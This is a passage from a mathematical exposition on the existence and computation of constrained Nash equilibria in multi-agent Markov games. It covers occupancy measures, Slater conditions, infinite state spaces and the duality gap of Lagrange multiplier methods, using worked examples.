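
Here d is the discounted occupancy measure, which gives a visit at step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, counting from t = 0. Summing the first line over all states shows that the entries of d sum to 1, so d is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. History-dependent policies yield no occupancy measures beyond those of stationary policies, as Singh and Hemachandra (2012) recall in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*. An agent that can't gain by deviating to a stationary policy therefore can't gain by deviating to a history-dependent one.

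The program always has a solution, because the strong Slater condition guarantees a feasible d and the feasible set is closed and bounded. The solutions also form a convex set, since any weighted average of two solutions is feasible and has the same objective value.

This convexity is the reason for working with occupancy measures, since the best-response policies themselves may not form a convex set, even for one agent. Suppose a robot enters a corridor with probability p and, once inside, takes a shortcut with probability q. The shortcut has reward 1 and constraint cost 1, and the expected cost can be at most 1/2. The policies p = 1/2, q = 1 and p = 1, q = 1/2 are both optimal. Their average, p = q = 3/4, takes the shortcut with probability 9/16 and violates the constraint. If we average the occupancy measures instead, the robot enters with probability 3/4 and takes the shortcut with probability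 1/2 overall. The corresponding policy, p = 3/4 and q = 2/3, is also optimal.

So the proof considers lists (d₁, …, dₙ), where dᵢ is a distribution over states and agent i's own actions. Dividing dᵢ(s, a) by the total that dᵢ assigns to state s gives agent i's policy. Let F map each list to the set of lists in which every agent's distribution solves its linear program against the other agents' policies from the original list. An arbitrary list may not describe any possible play, since d₁ and d₂ can give different frequencies for the same state. But if a list belongs to its own image under F, every dᵢ satisfies the flow equations for the same joint policy. Each agent's policy is then a best response to the others, so the policies form an equilibrium.

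The division fails if dᵢ assigns zero probability to some state. To avoid this, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak first assume that the game can start in any state. Every solution then assigns at least (1 − γ)μ(s) to each state s. For a finite game, we can restrict the search to distributions that meet this bound, which form a closed, bounded and convex set. For other starting distributions, they move a fraction 1/m of the starting probability to the missing states and adjust the thresholds slightly. They then show that as m grows, the equilibria of these modified games have a limit that is an equilibrium of the original game.

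If F has a closed graph, Kakutani's theorem now gives a list that belongs to its own image under F. A closed graph means that if a sequence of lists converges, and a sequence of best responses to them converges too, then the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the lists. The strong Slater condition is essential at this step.

Suppose the others' policies converge to π₋ᵢ, and agent i's best responses d¹, d², … converge to d. Expected costs vary continuously with the policies, so d is feasible against π₋ᵢ. Could some other feasible policy σ earn more than d? Against the k-th policies of the others, σ may exceed a threshold by a small amount τₖ, which goes to zero as k grows. But agent i also has a policy vₖ that stays at least ζ below its thresholds. If we mix the occupancy measures of the two, with weight λₖ = τₖ/(τₖ + ζ) on vₖ, the expected cost is at most

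(1 − λₖ)(α + τₖ) + λₖ(α − ζ) = α.

The mixture is thus feasible and can't earn more than dᵏ. As k grows, λₖ goes to zero, and the mixture's reward approaches that of σ. In the limit, σ can't earn more than d, so d is a best response. This is essentially Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's argument. Altman and Shwartz obtained the same continuity from the theory of how linear programs' solutions change with their coefficients.

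The proof doesn't give a method for finding the equilibrium. For two-player games in which only one player influences the transitions, Singh and Hemachandra turn the search into a minimisation problem. They pair each player's linear program with its dual and add up the differences between the two values. Since a program and its dual have equal values only at their optima, the sum is zero exactly at the equilibria and positive everywhere else. The problem is not convex, so a solver can get stuck before reaching an equilibrium, but the user can tell because the sum is still positive.

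### When there is no room to spare

Without a margin, best responses can be discontinuous. For example, suppose a driver speeds with probability p and an inspector checks with probability q. Speeding earns the driver 1. The inspector earns 1/2 by checking a driver who is speeding and loses 1/2 by checking one who is not, so its expected reward is q(p − 1/2). The driver must keep the probability of getting caught, pq, at or below α.

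If α is positive but below 1/2, the only equilibrium is p = 1/2 and q = 2α. The inspector is then indifferent between checking and not checking, and the driver speeds as often as the constraint allows.

Now let α be zero. If the inspector never checks, the driver is unconstrained and always speeds. If the inspector checks with any positive probability, the driver may not speed at all. The driver's best response therefore jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 and skips p = 1/2, the only value that leaves the inspector indifferent. There is no equilibrium, because the inspector wants to check every time if the driver always speeds and doesn't want to check if the driver never speeds.

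The driver has a feasible policy whatever the inspector does, which is never to speed. But its cost is exactly zero, so it meets the threshold without being below it. The same problem arises whenever a cost that can't be negative has a threshold of zero, as with a rule that two cars must never collide. Such a game may still have an equilibrium, but the Altman–Shwartz theorem does not guarantee one.

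An agent whose feasible set never changes needs no margin, because the margin only guards against that set shrinking. In Singh and Hemachandra's games, the player who has no influence on the transitions pays subscription costs. These depend on how likely the player is to choose each action in each state, but not on how often the state occurs or what the other player does. This player's feasible set is therefore fixed, and the strong Slater condition is needed only for the other player's constraints.

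### Long-run average costs

For long-run average costs, the flow equations have no starting term or discount factor, and an explicit constraint is needed to make the entries of d sum to 1. Altman and Shwartz also need an assumption they call ergodicity or irreducibility. Under any stationary policies, the states that the process keeps revisiting must form a single group, which it eventually reaches from any starting state.

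Without this assumption, a tiny change in policy can make the long-run average cost jump. Suppose a robot is in a room that costs 1 per step, and at each step it leaves for good with probability ε, after which it incurs no cost. If ε is positive, the robot eventually leaves, so its average cost is 0. If ε is zero, it stays forever, and its average cost is 1. With discounting, the assumption is unnecessary because a tiny change in ε changes the expected cost only slightly.

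### From Debreu to Rosen

In 1952, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that equilibria exist under constraints in one-shot games where each agent's feasible set may depend on what the others do. His theorem requires that every agent have a feasible response to everything the others might do, and that the best reward an agent can achieve vary continuously with the others' strategies. The helping game violates the first requirement. The game between driver and inspector with α = 0 satisfies the first but violates the second, because the driver's best reward falls from 1 to 0 as soon as the inspector begins to check. In finite discounted Markov games, the strong Slater condition ensures that both requirements hold.

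Jordan and Kamgarpour consider the first requirement restrictive. If some agents violate a joint safety limit, another agent may be unable to restore safety on its own. It may seem odd that existence depends on such situations, since they never arise in an equilibrium.

For shared constraints, Rosen's 1965 theorem avoids the problem. It assumes that each agent's reward is concave in its own strategy and that the feasible joint strategies form a convex set. For each feasible joint strategy x, the proof considers every feasible y that maximises Σᵢ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ), where uᵢ is agent i's reward and x₋ᵢ is the other agents' strategies in x. Kakutani's theorem gives an x for which y = x is a maximiser. No agent can gain from a feasible deviation from this x, because the gain would raise the sum above its maximum. Both x and y are always feasible, so it doesn't matter how an agent would respond to infeasible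 behaviour.

However, the feasible set of the two-agent game is not convex. The pairs p = 1/2, q = 1 and p = 1, q = 1/2 both have a cost of 1/2, but their average, p = q = 3/4, has a cost of 9/16. The robot example had the same numbers, but the robot could average occupancy measures, which the two agents can't do without a common signal. Shared constraints in Markov games typically involve products like pq, so Rosen's theorem rarely applies to these games.

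### Shared constraints without joint convexity

Jordan and Kamgarpour's own theorem concerns shared constraints that are well behaved for each agent separately. In terms of costs, it makes two assumptions:

- While the others' strategies are fixed, each agent's reward is concave in its own strategy and every shared cost is convex in it.
- At every feasible point where some constraints hold with equality, each agent can change its own strategy in a direction that lowers all of those costs at once.

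The second assumption applies a version of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, a standard condition in optimisation, to each agent separately. By the theorem, a constrained Nash equilibrium exists if both assumptions hold and some joint strategy is feasible.

The two-agent game meets both assumptions. Its reward and its cost pq are linear in p for fixed q, and linear in q for fixed p. On the curve pq = 1/2, agent 1 can reduce p to lower the cost at rate q, which is at least 1/2 on that curve. The same holds for agent 2 with p and q swapped.

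Two feasible sets from the same work illustrate the assumptions. Suppose that each agent picks one of two actions, with probabilities x₁ and x₂ of picking the second. The probability that they pick the same action is 1/2 + 2(x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2). The first feasible set requires

(x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) ≥ 0,

so the agents must match at least half the time. This set consists of two squares that touch at the point (1/2, 1/2), one with both probabilities at 1/2 or above and the other with both at 1/2 or below. At that point, neither agent can increase the product on its own, so the second assumption fails. Feasible responses jump there too. If x₁ is exactly 1/2, agent 2 may choose anything, but if x₁ is slightly larger, agent 2 must choose at least 1/2.

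Even so, this feasible set always has an equilibrium if each agent's reward is continuous and concave in its own strategy. If we confine the agents to the upper square, the game has an equilibrium by the standard theorem for unconstrained games. This point can fail to be an equilibrium on the full feasible set only if it is (1/2, 1/2) and some agent would gain by going lower. In that case, (1/2, 1/2) is not an equilibrium of the game confined to the lower square, so that game has an equilibrium elsewhere, which by the same reasoning is also an equilibrium on the full feasible set. The constraint qualification is therefore sufficient for existence but not necessary.

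The second feasible set requires

1/111 ≤ (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) ≤ 1/11,

so the agents must match between about 51.8% and 68.2% of the time. It consists of two separate curved bands, one with both probabilities above 1/2 and one with both below. Rosen's theorem does not apply, because the set is not convex. If x₁ = 1/2, agent 2 has no feasible response, so Debreu's theorem and the strong Slater condition are no help either. But Jordan and Kamgarpour's assumptions hold. Only one of the two limits can bind at a time, and because neither probability can equal 1/2, each agent can always move away from it.

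### How the proof copes with a nonconvex set

Kakutani's theorem needs a convex set, so Jordan and Kamgarpour use a fixed-point theorem for contractible sets, meaning sets that can be shrunk continuously to a point without leaving the set. A disc is one example. A ring is not contractible, and a continuous map from a ring to itself may have no fixed point, since rotating the ring moves every point. The feasible set of the two-agent game is contractible because scaling p and q down to zero by the same factor only lowers their product.

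A feasible set in several pieces can't be contractible as a whole, so the proof works within a single piece. The agents take turns switching to their best responses, because the result may be infeasible if they all switch simultaneously. At p = q = 1/2, for example, each agent's best response is 1, but if both switch, the cost is 1, which is too high. If agent 1 instead goes first, it moves to p = 1, agent 2 stays at q = 1/2, and the result is an equilibrium. Each turn stays within the same piece because an agent's feasible responses form a convex set, so it can move to the best one along a straight line.

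The proof subtracts a small multiple of the squared length of each agent's strategy from that agent's reward, which makes each best response unique. A full round of turns is then a continuous map from the piece to itself, so some joint strategy doesn't change during the round. Under that joint strategy, no agent changes its strategy on its turn, so each is already playing its best response. The proof then lets the subtracted term shrink to zero.

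It remains to show that each piece is contractible. For two agents, Jordan and Kamgarpour first move agent 2 to the centre of its feasible responses, then slide agent 1 towards a fixed value while keeping agent 2 at the centre. This works if each strategy is a single number, as in all the examples here.

The general proof moves each agent in turn to the centre of its feasible responses and stops after the last one. This procedure fails in the two-agent game. If q = 1, agent 1 can choose any p up to 1/2 and moves to 1/4, after which agent 2 moves to 1/2. If q is at most 1/2, agent 1 and then agent 2 move to 1/2. The procedure can therefore end at either (1/4, 1/2) or (1/2, 1/2), so it does not shrink the set to a point. The theorem may still be true in general, but it needs a different argument for more agents or larger strategy sets.

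Anyone who applies the theorem should also check that moving in the direction given by the second assumption keeps the agent within its strategy set. For instance, a probability that is already zero can't decrease. The assumption as written omits this condition, and without it the feasible responses can change discontinuously. Jordan and Kamgarpour include the condition in the corresponding assumption for their learning algorithm.

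### Why Markov games are harder

Jordan and Kamgarpour list Markov games among the cases that their theorem does not cover. Over several steps, an agent's expected cost is generally not convex in its own policy, even when the other agents' policies are fixed, as in the example of the robot in the corridor.

Switching to occupancy measures makes the agent's own reward and cost linear, but the set of possible occupancy measures now changes whenever another agent changes its policy. This is because the flow equations contain P̄, which depends on the others' policies. The flow equations are also equalities, so they can't hold with slack. The Altman–Shwartz proof still works because it treats the flow equations separately from the cost constraints and requires slack only in the cost constraints.

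For Markov potential games with shared constraints, existence is much easier to establish. Alatur and colleagues showed that any policy that maximises the potential function over the feasible set is an equilibrium. The potential function is continuous and the feasible set is closed and bounded, so a maximum exists whenever at least one product policy is feasible. Neither convexity nor a margin is necessary. Finding a feasible policy may still be hard, however. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that this problem is NP-hard in general, even with two agents and constraints that are linear in each agent's strategy.

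### Testing the strong Slater condition

In other Markov games, a modeller can try to verify the strong Slater condition. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, by Feng, Dorothy and Fu, reduces this check to one zero-sum game per agent, so the modeller does not have to check every possible policy of the other agents. Agent i's game leaves out the original rewards. In it, agent i tries to minimise the expected cost, while the other agents, merged into a single opponent, try to maximise it.

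If agent i can keep the cost below α in this game, it can do so whatever the others do. In practice, one finds an approximate equilibrium of the zero-sum game, in which neither side can improve the expected cost by more than ε′. If C is the cost at that equilibrium, the opponent can raise it to at most C + ε′, so agent i's policy guarantees a margin of at least

α − C − ε′.

The test computes this number for every agent and takes the smallest. If it is positive, the strong Slater condition holds with that margin.

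In the two-agent game, agent 1 chooses p to minimise pq, and agent 2 chooses q to maximise it. Agent 1 plays p = 0, so the cost is zero and the margin is 1/2. The driver can also guarantee a cost of zero, but with α = 0 the margin is zero, so the test does not establish that the game has an equilibrium.

Two-player zero-sum Markov games are much easier to solve than general ones. With a finite horizon, one can work backwards from the last step and solve a small linear program for each state. But the merged opponent can have many actions. With ten agents and five actions each, the opponent has 5⁹ joint actions, almost two million, in every state.

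A negative result doesn't prove that the condition fails. The approximation may have been too coarse, and Feng and colleagues note that a smaller ε′ can then turn the result positive. With three or more agents, the condition may also hold only in Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's weaker form, which requires a suitable response to each of the others' policies. The test checks Altman and Shwartz's form, which requires one policy that works against everything the others can do. For two agents, the two forms are equivalent by the minimax theorem.

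Suppose three agents each pick 1 or 2, and agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 if both of the others pick the same number as it does. Whatever policy agent 1 commits to, the others can both pick its more likely number, which makes its expected cost at least 1/2. But if agent 1 can respond to the others' policies, it can always keep its expected cost to at most 1/4. This is because agents 2 and 3 randomize independently, so the probability that they both pick 1 and the probability that they both pick 2 can't both exceed 1/4. If agent 1's threshold is 0.4, its zero-sum game gives a negative result, although it always has a response that keeps its expected cost strictly below the threshold.

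Feng and colleagues designed the test for a single shared constraint. If an agent has several constraints, passing the test for each one separately isn't enough, because one policy must satisfy them all. For example, an agent with two actions can play the first at most 40% of the time, or the second at most 40% of the time, but it can't do both.

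## Existence with infinite state spaces or separately moving agents

The existence proof for finite games uses the facts that every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence (compactness) and that expected rewards and costs vary continuously with the policies. Either property can fail in games with infinitely many states, such as those with a buffer that can hold any number of packets or a robot whose position can take a continuum of values.

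### What breaks

Suppose a robot starts on level 1 of an endless staircase. On each level it can either leave the staircase or try to climb. An attempt to climb succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the run. If the robot leaves at level k, it must wait 2ᵏ steps at a cost of 1 per step before the run ends. It reaches level k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so a plan to leave at level k has an expected cost of 2ᵏ/2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2 for every k. As k grows, these plans agree with "never leave" on more and more levels, but never leaving costs nothing. The expected cost drops from 2 to 0 in the limit because the robot waits only after reaching ever higher levels, which it does with ever smaller probability.

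A continuum of states causes a different problem. Suppose the two agents of the running example first see a number x, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that affects neither rewards nor costs. Under policy n, an agent plays action 2 exactly when the n-th binary digit of x is 1. If both agents use policy n, that digit serves as a common coin, so they earn 3.5 at an expected cost of 1/2 and neither can gain by deviating. The pair of policies is therefore a constrained Nash equilibrium for every n.

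These policies do not converge state by state, because at almost every x the digits keep switching between 0 and 1. To recover compactness, one has to compare policies by their averages over sets of states. For large n, the n-th digit is 1 on about half of any interval, so in this sense each agent's policies converge to "play action 2 with probability 1/2 at every x". But two agents who randomize independently like this earn only 2.75, at an expected cost of 1/4, and either could gain by playing action 2 more often, so the limit of these equilibria is not an equilibrium. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, point to an example built from similar oscillating functions to show that expected costs can be discontinuous.

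### Countably many states

If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, oscillation is harmless, because policies can converge in each state separately. For discounted games, one can then approximate the infinite game by finite ones. Keep the first m states and replace all the others by a single state without costs. If the costs lie between 0 and 1, and the process leaves the first m states within T steps with probability at most δ, this changes an expected discounted cost (multiplied by 1 − γ, as before) by at most

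δ + γᵀ.

Once this error is smaller than the margin in the strong Slater condition, the finite game has an equilibrium. As m grows, some subsequence of these equilibria converges in every state, and the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

The same bound δ must hold for all policies, which restricts the transitions. A 2006 theorem, proved by finite approximations, shows that equilibria exist in discounted games with countably many states and compact action sets, such as an interval of power levels. In *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021) describe the games this theorem covers as "nearly finite" in each transition. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak proved their 2021 theorem more directly, using occupancy measures.

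Without discounting, the problem from the staircase example can arise. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, study games in which agents collect rewards and costs until the process enters a set of final states. They call a game absorbing if the expected length of a run is finite under every policy, and uniformly absorbing if the expected number of steps after step n also goes to zero as n grows, uniformly over all policies. The staircase is absorbing because no policy has an expected run length above 4. It isn't uniformly absorbing because, for any n, the expected number of steps after step n is still almost 2 if the robot leaves at a high enough level.

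Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that, under their other assumptions, the set of occupancy measures is compact exactly when the game is uniformly absorbing. Discounted games are always uniformly absorbing. Discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, so the expected number of steps after step n is γⁿ/(1 − γ), whatever the agents do.

Their existence theorem assumes compact action sets, bounded rewards and costs, a Slater condition, and continuity of rewards, costs and transition probabilities in the actions. The game must also be uniformly absorbing, both from its starting distribution and from a reference distribution that covers every state the process can reach. With countably many states, these assumptions guarantee a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, and no agent can gain even by a feasible deviation that depends on the whole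 history. The absorption condition must also hold for correlated policies, even though the equilibrium is a product policy, because the fixed-point argument needs a convex set of occupancy measures.

### Additive rewards and transitions

For a continuum of states, one remedy is to exclude the products that caused the discontinuity. In their 2021 paper, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau assume that every reward, cost and transition probability is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action:

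c(s, a₁, a₂) = c₁(s, a₁) + c₂(s, a₂), and P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s′ | s, a₁) + P₂(s′ | s, a₂).

The expected value of such a sum depends only on how often each agent takes each action, not on how often their actions coincide. For instance, if the cost in the digit example were 1/2 for each agent that plays action 2, its expected value would be 1/2 for every n and in the limit.

With additive transitions, it is as if a lottery in each state picked one agent, whose action alone determined the next state. The lottery's odds don't depend on the agents' actions, because the probabilities of all next states must sum to 1 for every pair of actions, so the sum of P₁ can't depend on a₁, nor the sum of P₂ on a₂.

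The theorem covers discounted games with compact action sets. Rewards and costs must be bounded and continuous in the actions. The transitions must have a density with respect to some fixed distribution over states, and that density must also vary continuously with the actions. If each agent can meet its constraints with slack against every stationary policy of the other, the game has a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, and neither agent can do better within its constraints by switching to a history-dependent policy. The proof is for two agents, but Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau say it generalises easily to more. The 2023 theorem for absorbing games also covers additive games with a continuum of states.

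Additivity is a severe restriction for safety problems. When two agents have two actions each, a cost is additive only if the two diagonals of its table have equal sums. A collision cost that is 1 if both agents enter and 0 otherwise has diagonal sums of 1 and 0, so it is not additive. A cap on total emissions fits much better, because the total is the sum of each country's emissions.

### Approximate and correlated equilibria

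Without additivity, a game with a continuum of states may not have a stationary equilibrium. Levy and McLennan constructed a discounted game with no stationary equilibrium that has eight agents, finitely many actions and states between 0 and 1. Their game has no constraints, but it can be made a constrained game by adding a constraint that always holds, such as a cost of 0 with a threshold of 1. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show that the counterexample also works for constrained games, where the starting distribution is fixed in advance.

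They prove two weaker results for discounted games with the same kind of continuity in the actions. For every ε > 0, some stationary product policy exceeds no threshold by more than ε, and no agent can gain more than ε by a deviation that meets the original thresholds. To prove this, they divide the states into countably many cells, within which costs and transition probabilities are nearly constant, treat each cell as one state, and apply the theorem for countable games.

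This result requires no slack, only that each agent have some feasible response to every stationary policy of the others, because raising the thresholds slightly creates the slack. For example, the game between the driver and the inspector with α = 0 has no equilibrium, but p = 1/2 and q = 2ε is an approximate one. The driver exceeds its threshold by ε, and the only deviation that meets the original threshold is never to speed, which earns less. However, the approximate equilibrium may itself violate the constraints, which matters if the threshold is a hard safety limit. The definitions of approximate equilibrium in Alatur and colleagues and in Jordan and colleagues do not allow such violations.

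The other result concerns weak correlated equilibria, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's term for coarse correlated equilibria in which only feasible deviations count. A stationary one exists and meets the thresholds exactly if the Slater margin is the same for all stationary policies of the other agents.

The proof takes a limit of approximate equilibria as ε goes to zero. The digit example shows why this limit can be correlated: the policies converge to the coin policy if one tracks the frequencies of joint actions instead of each agent's own frequencies. In additive games the correlation does not change any agent's reward or cost, so each agent can play its own part of the lottery independently. This argument gives another proof of the 2021 existence theorem when the available actions are the same in every state.

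### Agents with separate states

In many applications, the agents don't affect each other's state transitions. Altman and colleagues model this by giving each agent i its own state sᵢ, with transition probabilities Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ). The agent sees only its own states and actions, but its rewards and costs can depend on every agent's. In their wireless example, a terminal's state is the quality of its radio channel, which it can influence by turning its antenna.

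Agent i's flow equations now contain only Pᵢ, so its possible occupancy measures form a polytope Dᵢ that stays fixed when the other agents change their policies. For long-run averages under stationary policies, the frequency of a joint state and action is the product of the agents' own frequencies:

Cᵢⱼ(d) = Σ cᵢⱼ(s, a) d₁(s₁, a₁) ⋯ dₙ(sₙ, aₙ).

The Markov game thus becomes a one-shot game in which each agent picks a point in its own polytope. Altman and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a stationary equilibrium exists, and note that Debreu's theorem for one-shot games would also work. They assume the strong Slater condition and ergodicity of each agent's state process. They also assume that agents do not observe their costs during play, because an agent could use those costs to infer the others' states and actions.

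Ergodicity must rule out cycles here. Suppose two agents start in the same room and both switch rooms at every step. Each spends half its time in each room, so the product formula gives one half as the fraction of time they share a room, although they are always in the same room. Zhang (2019), in *Discrete-Time Constrained Average Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, rules out such cycles by requiring the distribution over each agent's states to converge to the same limit from every starting state.

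Zhang also allows countably many states and unbounded costs. To keep probability from drifting off to ever higher states, he requires a function w that grows without bound along the states and whose expected value at the next step is at most βw + b, with β < 1. His example is a network of nodes that send packets from a buffer. A node transmits with power a, which is also the probability that a packet gets through, and K new packets arrive whenever the buffer is empty. Each node has limits on its average power and average queue length. At constant power a, the average queue length is

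E[K(K + 1)] / (2(a + E[K])).

If K = k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, this equals 2/(a + 1), or 4/3 at a = 1/2. The strong Slater condition therefore holds if the queue limit is above 4/3 and the power limit is above half the base power. The other nodes don't affect this check, because they affect only how much information the node conveys.

### Equilibria as solutions of one program

Singh and Hemachandra extend their minimisation approach to these games, and Zhang extends it to countably many states. Let r̄ᵢ and c̄ᵢⱼ be agent i's reward and costs averaged over the other agents' occupancy measures. The program is to minimise

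Σᵢ [ vᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼαᵢⱼ − Vᵢ(d) ]

over occupancy measures dᵢ in Dᵢ that satisfy all the cost constraints, multipliers λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, numbers vᵢ and functions hᵢ such that, for every agent i and all its states and actions,

vᵢ + hᵢ(sᵢ) ≥ r̄ᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − Σⱼ λᵢⱼc̄ᵢⱼ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + Σ Pᵢ(s′ | sᵢ, aᵢ) hᵢ(s′),

where the last sum runs over the next states s′. This inequality comes from the dual of agent i's linear program, and hᵢ measures how valuable it is to be in one state instead of another. By duality, vᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼαᵢⱼ is at least the reward of agent i's best feasible response, so the total is again zero exactly at the equilibria.

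For example, suppose each agent in the two-agent game has a battery. With a charged battery, an agent can play either action, but action 2 empties the battery with probability 1/4. With an empty battery, it must play action 1, and the battery is charged again at the next step. Let p and q be the fractions of steps in which agents 1 and 2 play action 2. Agent 1's battery is empty for a fraction p/4 of the time, so p ≤ 1 − p/4, which gives p ≤ 4/5. The same bound holds for q.

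Writing h₁ for the extra value of a charged battery, agent 1's dual inequalities are

- v₁ ≥ 3 − q, for action 1 with a charged battery;
- v₁ + h₁/4 ≥ 2 + 2q − λ₁q, for action 2;
- v₁ ≥ 3 − q + h₁, for an empty battery.

Agent 2's are the same with the roles swapped, and the objective is

v₁ + v₂ + (λ₁ + λ₂)/2 − 2(3 − p − q + 3pq).

At p = q = 1/2, the best choice for both agents is v = 2.9, h = 0.4 and λ = 0, which gives an objective of 5.8 − 5.5 = 0.3. Each agent could raise the reward from 2.75 to 2.9 by deviating alone and playing action 2 as often as its battery allows, and the objective is the sum of these two gains. At p = q = 1/√2, setting λ = 3 − √2, h = 0 and v = 3 − 1/√2 brings the objective to zero, so this point is still an equilibrium.

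The points p = q = 0 and p = q = 1/3 also remain equilibria. On the curve pq = 1/2, only the points with p and q between 5/8 and 4/5 remain equilibria. The batteries remove the most lopsided equilibria, because neither agent can always play action 2 while the other plays it less often.

The program is nonconvex because it contains products of the agents' variables, such as pq and λ₁q. When there are two agents and each agent's constraints depend only on its own states and actions, these products appear only in the objective. Singh and Hemachandra point out that the program is then quadratic, and that existing algorithms find the global minimum of such programs in finitely many steps.

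### Finite horizons

The product formula also holds at each step of a finite-horizon game, without any ergodicity assumption. Let dᵢ,ₜ(sᵢ, aᵢ) be the probability that agent i is in state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ at step t. Suppose the starting states are independent and each agent chooses its actions using only its own history and its own random numbers. Nothing then connects one agent's run to another's, so the runs are independent, and the expected cost is

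Cⱼ(d) = Σₜ Σₛₐ cⱼ(s, a) d₁,ₜ(s₁, a₁) ⋯ dₙ,ₜ(sₙ, aₙ).

Every term contains exactly one entry of agent i's occupancy measure, so if the other agents' measures are fixed, every cost and reward is linear in dᵢ = (dᵢ,₁, …, dᵢ,ₕ), where h is the last step. This fails if agents can see each other's states. For example, if a car brakes when it sees another car approach, its trajectory depends on the other car's.

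The time index is essential. Suppose the original two agents, without batteries, play (2,2) in one round and (1,1) in the next. Each plays action 2 half the time, so multiplying their overall frequencies gives a cost of 1/4 per round, but the true average is 1/2. Summing discounted visits over time would also lose this timing information.

Linearity takes care of one assumption in Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem for shared constraints, which requires rewards to be concave and costs convex in each agent's own strategy. A modeller would still have to check that some joint policy is feasible, and that each agent can lower all the binding costs at once by changing its own strategy. Because the costs are linear, the latter means that at every feasible d where some constraints bind, each agent i has an alternative dᵢ′ in Dᵢ with

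Cⱼ(dᵢ′, d₋ᵢ) < αⱼ for every binding constraint j.

For a given d this is a linear program, but the condition has to hold at every such d, and checking a few does not prove it for the rest. The gap in the theorem's proof also matters here, because the proof works only for two agents with one number each, while an occupancy measure usually contains many numbers.

### Learning with separate states

Separate states also make learning easier in one respect, because an agent's estimates of Pᵢ from its own experience stay valid while the other agents change their policies. Only its average rewards r̄ᵢ and costs c̄ᵢⱼ shift as the others learn.

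If the costs depend only on the agent's own states and actions, like power or queue length, they don't shift either. Each constraint then cuts a fixed piece off the polytope Dᵢ, leaving an unconstrained game on smaller polytopes. A learning method that handles any polytope of occupancy measures needs no multipliers for such constraints, though errors in the estimate of Pᵢ can still cause violations. With a shared cost, the feasible set changes during learning. In the battery example, agent 1 may play action 2 up to 4/5 of the time while q is at most 5/8, but only up to 5/8 of the time once q reaches 4/5.

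The existence theorem requires that agents not observe their rewards and costs during play, but a learning agent must observe them. An agent can meet both requirements by keeping its policy fixed within each run and using what it observed only to choose its policy for the next run.

Finding an equilibrium can still be hard. These games include all ordinary matrix games, in which each agent has a single state and no constraints. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is PPAD-complete even with two agents, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. In applications, designers may settle for letting agents respond to one another. Zhang mentions a monitoring system for energy-harvesting sensors that minimises transmissions subject to a required monitoring probability. Its designers used an algorithm based on best responses.

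## Testing whether Lagrange multipliers can be trusted

With one agent, adding the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier gives an unconstrained problem with the same optimal value. When several agents randomize independently, this new problem can have a higher optimal value than any feasible policy achieves, and its solutions can violate the constraint. The two-agent game is small enough to show where the single-agent argument fails.

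### Why the method is tempting

In a potential game with a shared constraint, the agents could find an equilibrium by maximising the potential Φ over the feasible policies, but they usually don't know Φ, and each agent's feasible policies depend on what the others do. Alatur and colleagues prove that replacing the constraint with a penalty λC, where λ is the multiplier and C is the shared cost, leaves an ordinary potential game. If only agent i changes its policy, its reward changes by as much as Φ and its penalty by as much as λC, so its reward minus its penalty changes by as much as Φ − λC.

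The argument requires every agent to have the same Lagrange multiplier for the same constraint. If only one agent were penalized for a constrained quantity that another agent also influences, the other agent would ignore the penalty, and the game with penalties might no longer have a potential function.

Unconstrained potential games are comparatively easy to learn. If each agent follows the gradient of its own reward, the agents reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², at least when they know the rewards and transitions. Researchers had reported good experimental results from using multipliers with cooperative teams, but without guarantees. Alatur and colleagues devised the two-agent game to show that no general guarantee exists.

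### Calculating the gap

The Lagrangian of the two-agent game is

L(p, q, λ) = 3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(1/2 − pq).

It is linear in p for fixed q and linear in q for fixed p, so its maximum lies at one of the four pure choices. Playing (1,1) gives 3 + λ/2 and playing (2,2) gives 4 − λ/2. The other two choices give 2 + λ/2, which is never the best. The dual function is therefore the same as for the single controller:

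D(λ) = max(3 + λ/2, 4 − λ/2).

| Multiplier λ | Best choice at this price | D(λ) | Cost of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,2) | 4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | (2,2) | 3.75 | 1 |
| 1 | (1,1) or (2,2) | 3.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 3/2 | (1,1) | 3.75 | 0 |

The minimum is 3.5, where the two lines cross, while the best feasible product policy, p = q = 1/√2, earns only 4.5 − √2 ≈ 3.086. The difference is the gap of √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. (Alatur and colleagues first give the optimum as about 3.09 and a few lines later as 3. The first figure is correct, and the gap is positive either way.)

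At λ = 1, exactly two product policies maximise the Lagrangian. One always plays (1,1), which is feasible but earns only 3 and uses none of the cost allowance. The other always plays (2,2), which costs twice what the threshold allows. The single controller could solve the problem by mixing these two policies, which independent agents can't do.

Changing the multiplier doesn't help. If λ is below 1, the agents should always play (2,2), and if it is above 1, they should always play (1,1). At λ = 3 − √2, the point p = q = 1/√2 is at least an equilibrium of the resulting unconstrained game, because each agent is indifferent between its actions. But it is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, which rises if the agents both raise their probabilities or both lower them. Agents that start near this point and follow the gradient will typically move away from it.

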